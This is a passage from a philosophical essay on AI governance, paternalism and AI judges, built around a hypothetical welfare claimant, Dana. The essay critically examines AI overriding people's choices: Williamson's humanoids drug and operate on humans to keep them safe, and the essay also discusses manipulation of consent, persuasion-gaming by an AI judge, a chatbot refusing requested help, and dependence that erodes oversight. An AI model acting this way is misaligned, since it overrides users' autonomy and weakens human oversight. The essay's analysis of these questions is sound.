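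Volkov's exemption also becomes less plausible as systems become more capable. Simple scoring software probably has no duties, but someone always chose to use it. A system that could govern for generations without human help would have to understand reasons and weigh people's interests, so it is much less obvious that it would owe them nothing.

### What different kinds of AI politics assume

Whether people need to take part in government depends on the purpose of democracy. Lechterman shows in *The Perfect Politician* that proposals for AI in politics differ on what that purpose is.

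Some proposals keep representative government but replace human politicians with AI. A chatbot called Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built one called SAM with similar aims. Lechterman thinks that such projects underestimate a politician's job, which includes striking bargains, managing staff and persuading people. The physicist César Hidalgo would instead give each citizen a personal bot, trained on that person's views, to negotiate laws with everyone else's bots. His proposal assumes that we have representatives only because a large country can't gather all its citizens to vote on everything. Lechterman replies that good politicians bring their own skill and judgement and have to compete for the approval of all their constituents.

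A second proposal, which the writer Jamie Susskind calls data democracy, would supplement or replace votes with evidence from people's purchases, travel and online searches. It assumes that people have political preferences before they take part in politics, and that their behaviour reveals those preferences. Lechterman objects that online behaviour may reveal people's vices better than their values, and that people work out what they want partly by arguing with others. If Dana looks at flats in another town every night, she may want to move, or she may be frightened and unable to sleep.

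The most radical proposal is an AI that governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good, considering people's preferences only when it thinks them relevant. Lechterman reserves the word "algocracy" for this, a narrower use than Danaher's. He argues that if democracy is valuable only for its results, people would be morally obliged to hand power to such an AI once it reliably did better. The view that democracy expresses equality between citizens may not justify keeping it either, because the AI would not live among them as a privileged superior. The remaining objection is that people would feel alienated from laws they had no part in making. Lechterman is unsure how much this matters, and thinks many people would put up with it for a large reduction in injustice.

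Many people already say they would accept some rule by AI. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was over 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. The survey predates the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so few respondents had used a capable AI system. It may also have measured dislike of politicians as much as trust in AI. Governments have since begun to experiment. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement.

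Popular support matters for legitimacy in the sociological sense, which is whether people believe that a power over them is rightful. Abiri (2026) uses this sense in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* and warns that people might not see even a perfectly benevolent AI as legitimate. He compares it to social media companies, which gave people new ways to speak and organise but still faced anger about who had put them in charge. Conversely, people might welcome a ruler that had no right to rule them.

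### Moral achievement and joint decision

Donahue thinks that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as distinct from individuals, enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. He calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection and holds that it applies no matter how good AI becomes at finding the correct decision.

Suppose two countries each abolish a cruel prison system. In one, citizens campaign for 20 years, lose several votes, change their neighbours' minds and win. In the other, the flawless system closes the prisons on its first day. The second country has the better result, but only the people of the first have done something they can be proud of. The objection therefore applies fully to the flawless system, because it leaves people nothing to put right.

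The prisoners might reasonably disagree about the value of this achievement, since they spent up to 20 more years in cruel conditions while their fellow citizens worked towards it. The objection is stronger when people learn from mistakes that mainly harm themselves, but it looks weak when others have to suffer for their moral education.

It is also unclear who the achievement belongs to. Estlund doubts that anyone has explained how a whole people could be an agent with moral claims beyond those of its members. Most members also do very little for any national reform. Perhaps individuals value belonging to a people that has done something good. If so, they could get some of that value from belonging to charities, churches and campaigns, though probably less if the AI system had already solved the problems these groups exist to address.

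*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) makes a related argument that does not depend on treating a people as a single agent. It draws on the political thinker Hannah Arendt to describe what is valuable about deciding things together. People meet as distinct individuals with their own views, judge a case by considering how it looks to the others, and sometimes start something none of them had planned. The article imagines readers who get talking in a bookshop and end up founding a book club, whereas an algorithm would only have compared their purchases and recommended another novel. It warns of "algorithm creep", in which algorithms take over decisions one by one and each step seems harmless, but together they leave few places where people can practise deciding as equals.

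Some of the article's claims about AI are out of date. It says a recipe program could not realise that the guests would rather order pizza and talk about their relationship problems, but a chatbot could now suggest that. Its claim that algorithms can find new means but not new ends is also doubtful, since a chatbot can propose a goal nobody in the room has thought of.

The argument about joint decision does not depend on these limits. If Dana and her neighbours meet about the mould, they may discover that the landlord raises the rent of anyone who complains, and form a tenants' union. If the flawless system had acted first, they would be better housed, but they would not have persuaded one another of anything or found a common purpose.

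### A people that votes for AI rule

People could choose to be governed by an AI system, rather than have one imposed on them as in the cases so far. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) begins with the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected legislatures with panels of about 300 citizens chosen by lot, with each panel responsible for one area of policy. Guerrero argues that these panels would respond better to public opinion and govern better. Slater points out that if only these two things mattered, a sufficiently good AI would be better still.

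He imagines an AI system called Landru, which learns what people want from surveys and social media. Its policies are so good that politicians start copying them. When one politician ignores its advice and things go badly, the outraged public votes in a referendum to let Landru make all policy from then on.

Slater thinks that Landru's laws would still lack authorisation. An employer can object if her assistant orders new furniture without asking, even if she was about to request the same furniture. If she had told the assistant to make such decisions, she would have no complaint, but the choice would still not be hers. Slater argues that a public, similarly, governs itself only if it is responsible for the shape of its common life, so it has to make enough of the important decisions. It also needs to know something about what it is approving and why. Not every citizen has to understand the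 AI's reasons, but some must be able to explain them to the rest, which they could not do if the AI were a black box.

One referendum is not enough, because self-government has to continue over time. Slater mentions a renewal vote every 50 years as one extreme. He doesn't specify how often people should vote, but he writes that the public needs more than an occasional say.

Suppose that Dana's country freely adopts the flawless system, votes on it again every five years and can end it by a simple majority. If the system also explains its policies, this arrangement answers much of Slater's objection. Even if Dana voted against the system, she would be no worse off in this respect than under a parliament she had voted against. The arrangement answers less of Donahue's objection. Adopting the system after an honest debate might be a moral achievement, and so might ending it, but the people would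 achieve little between votes. They would at least have chosen this loss, and their children could reverse it.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that legitimate authority depends on people's approval being conditional, and that approval of a supposed superintelligence would become unconditional because nobody would be qualified to resist its judgement. That goes too far as long as people can still vote to remove the system, since they don't need better judgement than the system to do so. They could end its rule because they disliked its priorities, or because they wanted to decide for themselves even if they did it worse.

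Over time, though, voters might become unable to use their right to end the system's rule. The system could become their main source of information about its own record, and after 30 years few people would know how to run a ministry. The right would then be like an employee's right to resign when there are no other jobs. To keep it usable, the country would need independent sources of information and enough trained people to take over.

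Slater also accepts a less drastic arrangement, in which the AI drafts and explains laws and the public decides whether to adopt them. Voters would sometimes reject a better law for a worse one. For most important questions this seems acceptable, because voters would be authorising particular laws instead of whatever the system did in the next five years.

### Legislatures, welfare offices and courts

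Parliament sets the benefit rules and officials apply them, so nobody expects citizens to vote on Dana's case. An AI system that applies published rules has as much authorisation as a clerk who does the same. A system that works out what is best in each case has much less, because it in effect makes a new rule each time without voters' approval. Slater briefly extends his argument to courts, saying it is doubtful that a sentence is really the court's if nobody in the court has knowingly authorised it. A judge who signs a draft without reading it would not solve this problem.

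A right of appeal to a tribunal would help Dana correct a mistake, but it would not authorise a system that no parliament had adopted. Abiri makes a similar point about Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. He argues that such a body can make the company's use of its power fairer but cannot show why the company should have that power.

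Danaher's demand for comprehension may be even stronger in a welfare office than in a legislature. Voters can judge a policy partly by its results, such as the number of children in poverty, without knowing how the AI designed it. Dana has only a single decision to judge, and she can't tell whether it is right unless someone explains it. She may also have a right to be heard in her own case, even if everyone has approved the rules.

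Estlund's objection hardly applies to simple calculations. Any reasonable person can accept that a machine adds up wages correctly, but they may not accept the result when it assesses whether a flat is suitable for a teenager or whether a landlord has acted reasonably. Welfare offices and courts decide such questions every day. Donahue's objection applies mainly to legislation, because creating a fair benefit system may be a moral achievement for a people in a way that calculating one family's payment is not.

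The Arendtian argument does apply to welfare offices. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* gives the example of social work, where the worker and the client should decide together what the help is meant to achieve, and where a questionnaire may miss important parts of the client's life. Claimants can also discuss the rules with one another, as a council of claimants does in Amsterdam. All of this can happen even if an algorithm calculates the payments.

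Another objection concerns offices more than legislatures. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree and resist from within. If a minister orders caseworkers to cut off families like Dana's, some will object, delay or tell a journalist. The flawless system would presumably refuse such an order too, but with the faulty one, the ministry could stop every payment overnight without any caseworker's cooperation.

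## Protection and paternalism: when keeping people safe overrides their choices

Suppose Dana's country adopted the flawless system by a fair vote and can remove it by another. The vote may give the system the right to make policy, but it doesn't determine what the system may do to Dana for her own good. The system predicts that her former partner will attack her if she stays in town. She has read the prediction and believes it, but she still wants to live near her job and her sister. Moving her against her will would be paternalistic, and that may still be objectionable even though the prediction is right.

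### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition is the usual starting point. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one party acts paternalistically towards another if:

1. the act, or the failure to act, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the first party does this without the other person's consent;
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare, or promote her interests, values or good.

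Moving Dana to save her life meets all three conditions. The second condition does not require her to object. If the system deleted a message from her former partner before she saw it, she would have neither agreed nor refused, but the deletion could still be paternalistic. Some philosophers find the word "only" in the third condition too strict. If the system moved Dana partly to protect her son, who might also be in the flat during an attack, it would not be acting only for her sake. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, treats such an act as paternalistic to the degree that concern for her motivates it.

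Protecting one person from another is not paternalism. When the police stop Dana's former partner at her door, they do so because he is about to hurt somebody else. Glod's *Why Libertarians Should Take Paternalism Seriously* makes the same point about speed limits, which exist mainly to protect other motorists. Dana may still have begged the police not to arrest him, because she fears his revenge or still loves him. They can reply that stopping violent people is a public matter, so she can't waive it on everyone's behalf.

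That reply is weaker if a court bans him from visiting Dana when she wants him to. The court is then restricting him to protect her from a risk she has accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this impure paternalism and gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers for the good of smokers. Much depends on whether Dana has accepted the risk freely, because someone who has been threatened may also say that she wants a visitor.

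Soft and hard paternalists disagree about whether it is ever right to stop someone who understands the danger, for their own good. Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger, and let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then. If Dana believes that her former partner has moved abroad, a soft paternalist could delay her at the door long enough to tell her he is back, but only a hard paternalist could keep her in once she knew.

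Paternalism can also be divided by whether it corrects someone's means or her ends. If Dana wants above all to be safe but keeps putting off changing the lock, a system that changes it without asking corrects her means. If she would rather run the risk than lose daily contact with her sister, moving her overrides her ends. Begon (2016) points out in *Recent Work on Paternalism* that some writers use "soft" and "hard" for this distinction too. A policy described as soft may therefore still override a fully informed choice.

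Soft paternalism could justify a great deal of interference, because hardly any choice is fully informed, calm and well reasoned. A system that could detect tiredness, fear and false beliefs would find some defect in most of Dana's decisions. Begon also warns that people may set the threshold for a voluntary choice according to whom they already mistrust, and officials may be quick to attribute a decision like Dana's to fear. Some people value acting on impulse, so making them stop and think goes against their settled values.

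The philosopher Jason Hanna thinks the line between soft and hard paternalism fails altogether. Cohen's review of Hanna's *In Our Best Interest* (2018) explains one of his arguments, which responds to the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. Feinberg would not let the state make motorcyclists wear helmets, but would let it make them take a safety course and then decide for themselves. Hanna replies that compulsory courses also restrict riders for their own good. That's true, but a course ends and leaves the decision with the rider. Similarly, telling Dana the facts before she goes out leaves the decision with her, while moving her does not.

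### What remains of Mill's argument

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that a person should be free to act on his own judgement, "at his own cost", in matters that concern only himself. One of his reasons was that ordinary adults know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do, and care more about how their lives go. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true of most people but not of the person concerned. Mill therefore thought that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly.

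Defenders of paternalism can answer Mill's argument from knowledge even without AI. Glod gives the example of a heavy smoker who badly wants to live to see his grandchildren. He knows what he wants but isn't choosing the best way to get it, perhaps because his will is weak. Mill's argument is weaker still against the flawless system, which assesses the danger more accurately than Dana does and fits its decision to her in particular. Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), argued that utilitarian reasoning like Mill's can establish only a presumption against interference. That presumption gives way when the protector knows better, which would nearly always be the case with the flawless system.

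Even so, superior knowledge is first a reason to inform Dana. Once she understands the prediction, any remaining disagreement isn't due to ignorance. She may lack the willpower to do what she thinks best, or she may give her sister's interests more weight than the system does, and more facts about the former partner wouldn't resolve either.

Begon reports George Tsai's argument that even giving people reasons can be paternalistic if it comes so early that they have no chance to think for themselves. If a system presented Dana with a complete case for moving before she had considered the question, she would have little left to do except agree.

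Mill also gave an argument that doesn't depend on knowledge. He wrote that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is best in itself. If deciding for herself is part of Dana's good, then moving her by force takes away some of the good the move is supposed to protect. This makes paternalism harder to justify but does not rule it out. A system that gave her independence proper weight could still conclude that she would lose more by being killed than by being moved.

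The system might claim to be acting on Dana's own values. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judging someone mistaken by a standard internal to her point of view, which can include her "true" or "ideal" self, from judging her by an outside standard. Internal paternalism looks more respectful, and may be so when the person would recognise the mistake once someone explained it, as the smoker probably would. But it is also easier to abuse, because if the system says that the true Dana wants to move, it can treat every refusal by the actual Dana as further evidence that she is confused.

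### Whose decision it is

Feinberg's main argument against hard paternalism concerns authority, so it applies even if the protector is always right. In *Legal Paternalism*, he compares the principle that the state may protect people from themselves with a parent's claim to know best. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he answers this principle by modelling personal sovereignty on the sovereignty of nations. One country may not take over another merely because it would run the other's economy better. Similarly, a person who risks his life has the right to decide what to do with it, because "it belongs to him and to no one else" (quoted in Richard Arneson, *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, 2005).

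Feinberg limited this right to matters in which other people's interests are not directly involved. Dana's decision to stay directly affects her son, who lives with her. The danger to him could justify intervention that the danger to her could not. But if he could stay with his aunt while the danger lasted, it might not justify moving them both.

Critics also find personal sovereignty too absolute. Feinberg said that no interference with it is trivial, but the philosopher Peter de Marneffe, whose work Begon discusses, thinks that having to wear a seatbelt doesn't diminish an adult's standing as an independent person. Others point out that some choices destroy the capacity to choose, such as selling oneself into slavery or taking a drug that ruins the mind, so someone who values autonomy has a reason to limit it now to preserve it later. Dana, for example, would have no autonomy left if she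 died. But that reason alone would also allow the state to ban mountaineering, so the argument should apply only when the danger is likely and imminent enough.

Seana Shiffrin, another philosopher, thinks paternalism need not restrict anyone's liberty. In her account, which Fox quotes, paternalists aim to affect another person or her legitimate sphere of agency, and substitute their own judgement or agency for hers because they consider theirs superior. They do this in matters that concern her interests or that she is entitled to control. Shiffrin thinks this shows a lack of respect for the person's capacity to judge and act, or for her right to be in charge.

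This view is harder to apply to the flawless system because its judgement really is superior. According to Begon, David Enoch argues that believing something true about Dana doesn't insult her, because people should believe what the evidence shows. Acting on the belief can still wrong her, since her autonomy gives others a reason to disregard the belief when they decide how to treat her. An official may be certain that Dana will choose badly and still have no right to choose for her.

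Daniel Groll goes further by distinguishing between treating a person's will as one very weighty consideration and treating it as settling the matter. Suppose the system works out that moving Dana would make her so miserable that she is better off staying, and therefore lets her stay. It has done what she wants, partly because she wants it, but on Groll's view it has still treated her paternalistically, because it would have moved her if it had judged that she would be better off. Groll's argument suggests that the effective freedom Keleher describes is not enough in matters that are people's own to decide. In one of his examples, a surgeon fears that a patient will refuse an operation and so performs it before the patient wakes up. The surgeon acts paternalistically even if the patient would have agreed.

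Shiffrin's definition also means that withholding help can be paternalistic. In one of her examples, someone refuses to help a friend put up shelves because it would be good for the friend to learn carpentry. The refusal doesn't force the friend to do anything, but it rests on distrust of her ability to decide what to learn. A system that withholds help for fear of making people passive can be paternalistic in the same way. If Dana asks it to write her complaint about the mould and it refuses so that she will practise standing up for herself, it imposes a lesson she didn't ask for. Forcing choices on people can be disrespectful for the same reason, for instance when they have asked not to be given an option that tempts them.

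Fox thinks paternalism carries no special insult and shows the same lack of respect as many other wrongs, such as burglary. In Fox's view, concern for the person makes it somewhat less insulting, since it at least recognises that she matters. Cornell (2015) argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that the act is wrong because of what it expresses, whatever the motive. Fox's view would make the flawless system's interference easier to forgive than the ministry's, if the system can feel concern at all, but Cornell's would not, because the message to Dana is the same. *Self-Respect Paternalism* suggests that interference may even be more respectful than leaving people alone, as when a law requires women to vote even if they think politics is only for men.

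Hanna offers the most direct challenge to objections against paternalism. He thinks that advancing someone's interests is always a reason to intervene, and that intervening is permissible when it is in her best interest overall and wrongs nobody else. Many complaints about paternalism are about clumsy or corrupt paternalism, and a flawless system would be neither clumsy nor corrupt. Cohen finds the argument very strong if all that matters is that people end up doing what they have most reason to do. But a reasonable person might rather be free to fail than have others prevent her failures. She doesn't want to fail, but she may still deny that others may overrule her for her own good.

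Cohen's reply seems right about Dana's job, her diet and where she spends her evenings, but it is harder to accept when she faces a high risk of death. But here the danger comes from a man who has no right to attack her. The system can restrict him, guard the flat or put an officer in the street before resorting to moving her, and none of these measures requires her to give up anything that is hers. Moving her puts the burden of her protection on her, the victim. Police forces already assess this kind of danger with software such as Spain's VioGén, and they too can choose whom to restrict.

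### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) depicts protection without limits. An inventor called Sledge has built robots called humanoids, whose single Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm." They cook, clean and build beautiful houses, but they also stop people from driving, using sharp tools or playing rough sports, and they fit doors that only a humanoid can open. They give people who remain unhappy drugs or brain surgery. When Sledge tries to destroy the humanoids, they operate on him too, and he wakes up contented. The main character, Underhill, finally assures them that he is perfectly happy so that they won't operate on him.

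Under the directive, the humanoids must serve, obey and guard people. Serving does no harm by itself. The trouble comes from guarding, which takes priority over obeying and covers dangers that people choose for themselves. The humanoids won't follow any order from Underhill that involves a risk to him. Sledge made this worse by designing them so that no human could change the directive. He had seen his planet destroyed in a war and no longer trusted people with that power.

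If obedience always came first, Dana's former partner could order a humanoid to open her door. A better rule would have the humanoids obey competent adults who risk only themselves, but put protection first when one person threatens another. Underhill could then have kept his tools, and Dana would still have had a guard at the door. This is close to the line that Mill and Feinberg draw.

A defender of the flawless system might say that the humanoids have a crude idea of harm, which counts a cut finger but not the misery of having nothing to do, and that a wiser guardian would let people keep their tools. It probably would, because the benefits outweighed the cuts, but by Groll's test Underhill would still not be in charge of his own workshop. He would have his tools back, which is most of what he wanted, and he might reasonably care less than Groll does about being in charge.

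### Chatbots that look out for their users

AI companies already have to decide when to protect people from themselves, because many users tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In *Helping People When They Need It Most* (2025), OpenAI explained that human reviewers could alert the police to a user who planned to harm others, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. ChatGPT would direct those users to crisis lines and professional help. This policy quite closely follows the distinction between harm to others and harm to oneself.

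OpenAI treats teenagers differently from adults. In September 2025 it introduced controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's. If the software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and alert the parents if they see signs of acute distress. OpenAI also announced that it would estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and give those who seem to be under 18 a more restricted version. When it is unsure, it assumes the user is under 18, and adults can get the full version back by proving their age.

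These measures interfere with people to different degrees. A message with a crisis line number gives the user information and leaves the choice to her, so it is barely paternalistic, if at all. Parental alerts are paternalistic, but Mill exempted children from his principle, and most people accept that parents may need to know if a child's life is in danger. Still, some teenagers may stop confiding in the chatbot, or the alert may go to a parent who is part of the problem. Age prediction also affects adults. A 30-year-old whom the software mistakes for a teenager has done nothing to show that she needs protection, yet she must give up some privacy to escape it.

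*Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that clinicians compared replies from a newer and an older model in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found about half as many undesirable replies from the newer one. This is good evidence that the replies improved by the clinicians' standards. The comparison does not show how many users came to less harm, how many alerts were false alarms, or what frightened users did after the conversation ended, and these are the effects that would have to justify overriding someone's choice.

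Dana's son might tell a chatbot that he is going to wait for her former partner with a kitchen knife. That message would be a threat to another person, a sign that the child is in danger, and a plea for help. Alerting Dana would respect her role as his mother and might save a life, but her son would also learn that what he types is not private, and he might not disclose such thoughts again.

### AI designed for flourishing

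Crisis intervention aims to prevent the worst outcomes. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) uses its title term for developing AI systems that remain safe and also actively support human and ecological flourishing. The team, which includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compares today's AI safety work to a psychology that studied only mental illness. A chatbot can avoid every forbidden answer and still flatter or distract its users. The paper argues that users should direct their own flourishing and that systems should allow for many views of what flourishing is.

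Laukkonen and colleagues' proposal depends on the gap between what people prefer now and what is good for them. Users may like flattery more than truth, or a quick answer more than understanding. Under the proposal, AI would sometimes resist a short-term preference that conflicts with a long-term goal the user has stated. Laukkonen and colleagues compare this to consulting a doctor or lawyer, whose judgement clients want but whose advice they can reject. They recognise the danger of paternalism and distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces the goals.

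In Dworkin's terms, guidance corrects only a person's means to her own ends, and consent removes the second condition for paternalism, that she has not agreed to the interference. This works well as long as the consent lasts. Suppose Dana asks a chatbot in January to stop her from contacting her former partner, and in March orders it to send him a message. Refusing would hold her to her January decision, as the sailors held Ulysses to his when they left him tied to the mast, but obeying would make the January request of little use. A sensible compromise is a delay of a day or two that she agreed to in advance, after which the chatbot follows her March decision. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an AI may constrain or redirect a user for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing.

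Users also have a say only late in the process. Under the proposal, developers would select training material that shows kindness, moral reasoning and good relationships long before any user states a goal, and somebody has to choose what counts as a good example. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that no neutral standpoint exists, and propose that communities and other institutions adapt the models to their own values so that a few laboratories don't decide for everyone. This spreads the power to define a good life, but Dana could still end up with a system whose values her community chose and she rejects.

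A chatbot can influence people without refusing them anything. If it always lists the safest option first, it is using what the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a nudge, a way of presenting choices that predictably changes what people do without ruling anything out or greatly changing their incentives. Nudges may not meet Dworkin's first condition, since people can ignore them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the view that a nudge limits someone's autonomy if she would reject its influence once she knew about it. It also reports a study of end-of-life care in which a default choice worked just as well when people learned that it was chosen for its effect. If that result holds more widely, designers have little excuse for hiding the nudges they use.

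It is too early to say whether such systems make people's lives better. Laukkonen and colleagues say that existing tests of flourishing mostly assess answers to single questions, and they call for studies that follow users over time to see whether an AI builds their skills and independence or makes them dependent on it. Without such studies, a developer who overrides what a user asks for in order to promote the user's flourishing is relying on an untested prediction.

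### From best interests to supported decisions

Disability law has dealt with similar questions for much longer. Under traditional guardianship, a court finds that an adult can't manage her affairs and appoints somebody to decide for her in her "best interests". The guardian may be kind and competent, but the adult may lose the right to choose where she lives, how she spends her money or whom she marries, even if the court doubted only one of her abilities.

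Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity here means both holding rights and being able to exercise them, for instance by signing a contract or refusing an operation. States must give people who find decisions difficult access to the support they need, rather than take this capacity away. Safeguards must ensure that the support respects the person's "rights, will and preferences" and is free of undue influence and conflicts of interest.

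Support can mean a plain-language explanation, more time, a communication device or a trusted friend who comes to the meeting. Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, in force since 2023, matches support to the person's needs. Someone may appoint an assistant who helps her obtain and understand information, while she makes the decision alone. If that isn't enough, she may appoint a co-decision-maker, and the two decide jointly. A court can appoint a representative to decide for her on specified matters only if neither arrangement is enough, and the representative must still give effect to her will and preferences as far as practicable.

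The UN committee that monitors the convention would go further than Ireland. In its *General Comment No. 1* (2014), it argued that poor decision-making skills never justify removing legal capacity, and that states must replace guardianship with support. If nobody can find out what a person wants despite serious efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on what they think is best for her. They can do this by, for example, asking what she said and valued in the past.

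The dispute is about the hardest cases. A woman in a coma cannot express a choice, so someone else must decide for her, whatever the law calls it. A man in a psychotic episode may refuse food because he believes it is poisoned. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights*, argued that a complete ban on substitute decisions could deny such people treatment and threaten their rights to health and life. Canada, when it ratified the convention, reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances. Defenders of the committee reply that other adults may make dangerous decisions without losing their rights, and that officials have long used exceptional cases to justify controlling people in ordinary situations.

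One difficulty is that will and preference can conflict. While well, someone with bipolar disorder may ask her doctors to treat her during her next episode even if she objects, and then object when the episode comes. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has suggested that her "will" consists of her deeper, settled commitments, and that these should usually prevail over what she prefers during the episode. This may be the best way to respect her, particularly if she put the request in writing. But it also brings back the risk in Ben-Moshe's internal paternalism, because other people have to decide which of her statements expresses her real self, though a written request gives them less room to invent that self.

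Nobody doubts Dana's capacity, so she has a stronger claim to decide than some of the people the convention protects. The flawless system could be an unusually good supporter by explaining the danger in terms she understands, finding out whether her employer has a branch in the other town, and helping her talk to her sister about moving too. If she still refused, it would guard the flat and keep the offer open. The committee's approach would let her refuse even this help.

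Keeping support free of undue influence would be the hardest requirement to meet. A human supporter can push someone towards a decision, but a friend or a court may notice. The flawless system would identify which facts frighten Dana, which memories make her give in, and what time of day she finds it hardest to say no. It could get her to consent to almost anything without lying to her, and she would sincerely say that she had made up her own mind.

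## Legal judgment: whether people are owed a human judge

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2019) argued that people should accept an AI judge's rulings if its opinions persuade experts as often as a human judge's do. He would in principle let such a system sit on the Supreme Court. But a system that could talk someone into almost anything could also write very persuasive judgments. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) found no reason that holds in general for entitling people to a human decision-maker. He would still keep machines away from decisions with an ethical element, which include much of what courts do.

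### Persuasion as the test

Volokh models his test for AI judges on Alan Turing's, under which a computer counts as thinking if its conversation passes for a person's. An AI program and about ten average human judges would write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would read the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program would pass if it persuaded the panel at least as often as the average human did. It would not have to match the best judges, because most people's cases are not decided by them.

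The program would choose its rulings in a similar way. For each possible result, it would write the most persuasive opinion it could and estimate how persuasive that opinion was. It would then issue the opinion it rated highest. Volokh would judge opinions by persuasiveness rather than correctness because lawyers disagree about what is correct, and because anyone who finds an opinion fully persuasive already thinks it is correct. Findings of fact would need a different test, using recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth.

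He would introduce the program in stages, starting by having it draft opinions for human judges. If the judges almost never had to change its drafts, the courts could let it decide alone, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's briefs once she becomes a partner.

The test has a gap, though, because a very good writer can make either side of a close case convincing. Suppose the program could persuade the panel either that the landlord must treat the mould or that Dana caused it. The panel reads only the opinion that the program issues, so the program passes whichever side it picks. Volokh answers worries about manipulation by pointing out that retired judges have decades of practice in resisting it, but that may be little protection against a system that has learned what persuades retired judges. A better test would show the panel the best opinion for each side.

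The flawless system would pass even this stricter version. Volokh thinks we should judge a judge by output, not method, so he would then see no reason to care how the system reached its decisions. Anyone who still wants a human judge has to name something that a correct and convincing ruling can lack.

### The European right and how courts read it

European law already gives people a limited right to have a human involved in decisions about them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, entitles them not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on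 a contract or on consent, she can give her view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. As Huq notes, the regulation does not cover criminal and security investigations.

Courts have not read the word "solely" as letting an organisation escape by having a clerk approve whatever the computer proposes. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had dismissed drivers by solely automated means, because its staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it, even though they formally decide whether to make the loan.

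If Dana lived in the EU, the ministry therefore could not avoid Article 22 just by having an official sign each decision about her benefit. But Article 22 may not give her much protection. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that the law gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review. Parliament could also authorise the system by statute.

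The idea has spread well beyond Europe, and *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China and the United States among those that have endorsed some version of it. Huq asks what would justify such a right. He takes it to mean that a human must exercise judgment after the machine has classified someone, since people already take part earlier by designing and training the system.

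### Accuracy

Huq argues that the prospect of humans catching a machine's mistakes does not justify a right to a human judge, because the law promises people only a process that keeps errors to an acceptable level, not a correct decision. Human review can add errors as well as remove them. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, for example, the differences between judges' sentences increased sharply. When probation officers overrode a risk-assessment tool, they made its predictions less accurate overall.

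*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports laboratory studies in which people did as well as algorithms, so the evidence on prediction is less one-sided than Huq suggests. Even so, if the system is flawless, Dana cannot claim a human judge on grounds of accuracy, because any change a human made to its factual findings would be a mistake.

A person has a much stronger claim to human review when the automated system is faulty. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official checked the result and found the mistake. Huq worries that a general right to human review would produce more errors than it corrected, and suggests a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision instead. But improving the system later would not have helped Taylor, who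 had already lost her assistance. An authority could limit the risk Huq describes by letting a human reopen a case only when the claimant points to a specific error or new information.

### Being heard

Many people feel that having their day in court means telling their story to someone who listens. The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges cannot reproduce this feeling because they compute rather than deliberate. On this view, the flawless system might take account of everything Dana told it and still not have heard her.

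Huq doubts that this supports a right to a human decision-maker. Criminal defendants usually speak through lawyers, so he thinks the law protects their choice of representative more than their personal participation. Facing a human can also be humiliating. An official may judge someone after a few minutes, take a dislike to her, or make her discuss her failings in public. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. Huq suspects that the wish for a human listener is partly a habit that our children may not share.

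Dana might well prefer to tell a machine about her former partner's threats, while another claimant might feel insulted at having to do so. This difference is a reason to let people choose, which Huq's argument does not rule out, but not a reason to insist on a human judge for everyone.

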